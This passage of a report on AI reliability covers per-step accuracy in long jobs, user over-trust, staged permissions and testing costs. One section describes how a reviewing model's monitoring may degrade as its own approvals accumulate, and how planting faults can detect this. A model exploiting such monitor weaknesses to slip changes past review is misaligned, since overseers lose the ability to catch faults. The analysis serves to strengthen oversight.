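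Anthropic responded by applying the stricter safeguards while the question remained open. It also introduced Risk Reports, which cover a model's abilities together with the ways it might cause harm and the protections in place. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps these reports. Google DeepMind (2025) also combines early-warning tests with a broader assessment of each risk. Such overall judgements can account for composition, but outsiders will find them harder to check than a fixed score.

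### How reliable each step must be

An employer, by contrast, needs more than one success in ten attempts. If a job has 50 necessary steps and the model cannot repair its errors, it must get each step right about 99.9% of the time (0.95^(1/50)) to complete 95% of jobs.

| Accuracy per step | Share of 50-step jobs completed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

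A short test cannot establish accuracy this high. If a model answers 100 probes without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 3%, a rate at which the model would complete only 22% of the jobs. The employer would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that accuracy is at least 99.9%.

Completing 59 whole jobs in a row would give the same confidence that the model completes at least 95% of such jobs. Those jobs also contain about 3,000 steps, so the amount of work is similar. But the trial tests each step under the conditions of the job, including whether the model takes the step without being told that it is needed. Whole jobs are therefore usually a better use of a budget for testing reliability, unless they are much harder to grade.

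### What people infer from correct answers

Most users never run such a trial. They see a model answer some questions and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of these guesses across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent ways that software could predict. But the models did not always succeed where people expected, and where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

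A better model can produce a worse net result because people trust it with more work. Suppose a correct result gains 1 point and a mistake loses 10. A weak model makes obvious errors, so people give it only 20 easy jobs. It gets 19 right and one wrong, for a net gain of 9 points. A stronger model answers a few difficult questions well, so people give it 80 jobs. It gets 70 right and 10 wrong, for a net loss of 30 points.

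Vafa and colleagues used questions from standard benchmarks, so their experiment did not test the larger inference from a correct answer to the ability to do a long job. That inference may be riskier. An employee who can explain a company's refund rules will usually remember them while dealing with a customer, but models have often failed to use rules they could state. In the later medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people had trouble judging even single pieces of advice. CADE notes that the International AI Safety Report also warns of automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output with too little scrutiny.

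### Models that review other work

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's output. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring should reveal mistakes and unauthorised actions in time for someone to intervene, but that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

A test of a code-reviewing model might show it a program and ask whether the program has a security flaw. The question prompts the model to look for one, and about half of the programs in such a test may be faulty. In a long session of real work, the same model might review 1,000 changes, of which five are faulty, with nothing to indicate which ones. By the 900th change, its context may hold hundreds of its own approvals.

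Something like self-conditioning could then make another approval more likely. Reasoning models did not show that effect in the running-sum experiments, however, so a modern reviewer may not either. A mistake would also be harder to notice than in most jobs, because a reviewer that approves a faulty change may get no sign of the error, whereas a coding agent may see a failed test.

A company can check for a decline by planting known faults at random points in the shift and giving the model the same changes in fresh prompts. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 85%, it would need to plant about 140 faults early in the shift and another 140 late in it. It would also have to keep them all out of the finished product.

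Starting a new context for every change would prevent earlier approvals from influencing later ones, but the reviewer could then miss a problem spread across several changes that each look harmless. For this reason, OpenAI improved the ability of Astra's safeguards to consider several conversations together and gave its monitoring systems more context on high-risk users.

### Safeguards and their costs

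The most direct precaution is a trial in the real workflow or a close copy. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) explains that the British government began trying models in its own cyber defence partly because artificial environments give a limited understanding of them. AISI describes a trial on a copy of a real system, in which a model found a five-step attack that routine review would probably have missed. The whole project took staff two weeks and used less than £1,000 worth of tokens.

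A trial like this can show what a model is able to do, but showing that the model is reliable takes more time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At those rates, 59 runs would take about 900 hours of running time and cost about $10,000, excluding the cost of paying people to examine the results.

Checks between steps can make a fairly reliable model much more useful. Suppose a model gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time, a check catches 90% of its errors, and the model gets one more attempt after each error caught. It then completes 95% of jobs, up from 61% without the check. If the check catches only half of the errors, perhaps because the reviewer has become less careful, the model completes 78%. Voting on each step can automate some of this checking, but only where software can compare the answers.

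The checks also take time and produce false alarms. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a 50-step job will have about one false alarm on average. OpenAI warns that its monitoring of Astra may sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In some products, a user can review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops.

Shorter tasks let fewer errors accumulate before someone checks the work. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes about 90% of ten-step tasks, so an employer could divide the 50-step job into five parts and inspect the result of each. The person who divides the job must then decide what comes next and give the model all the information it needs. Starting a fresh conversation for each part is not enough if the files already contain errors, as the experiments with chains of bugs showed.

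Expanding a model's permissions in stages limits the damage it can do while evidence builds up. A shop could let a model draft orders for a month, then place small ones, and only later place large ones without approval. The main drawback is delay. At one job per working day, 59 jobs without a failure take about 12 weeks, and the 299 needed to support a 99% success rate take more than a year. Models are improving so quickly that the shop will probably want to switch to a new one long before then.

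A record of past successes becomes weaker evidence whenever the model or harness changes, because a new version may fail in different places even if it is better on average. The record is also weaker evidence for new kinds of work. For example, 59 small orders placed correctly may not include any from a supplier who demands payment in advance. The shop can repeat a sample of old jobs after each update. However good the record becomes, it can also keep requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as large payments.
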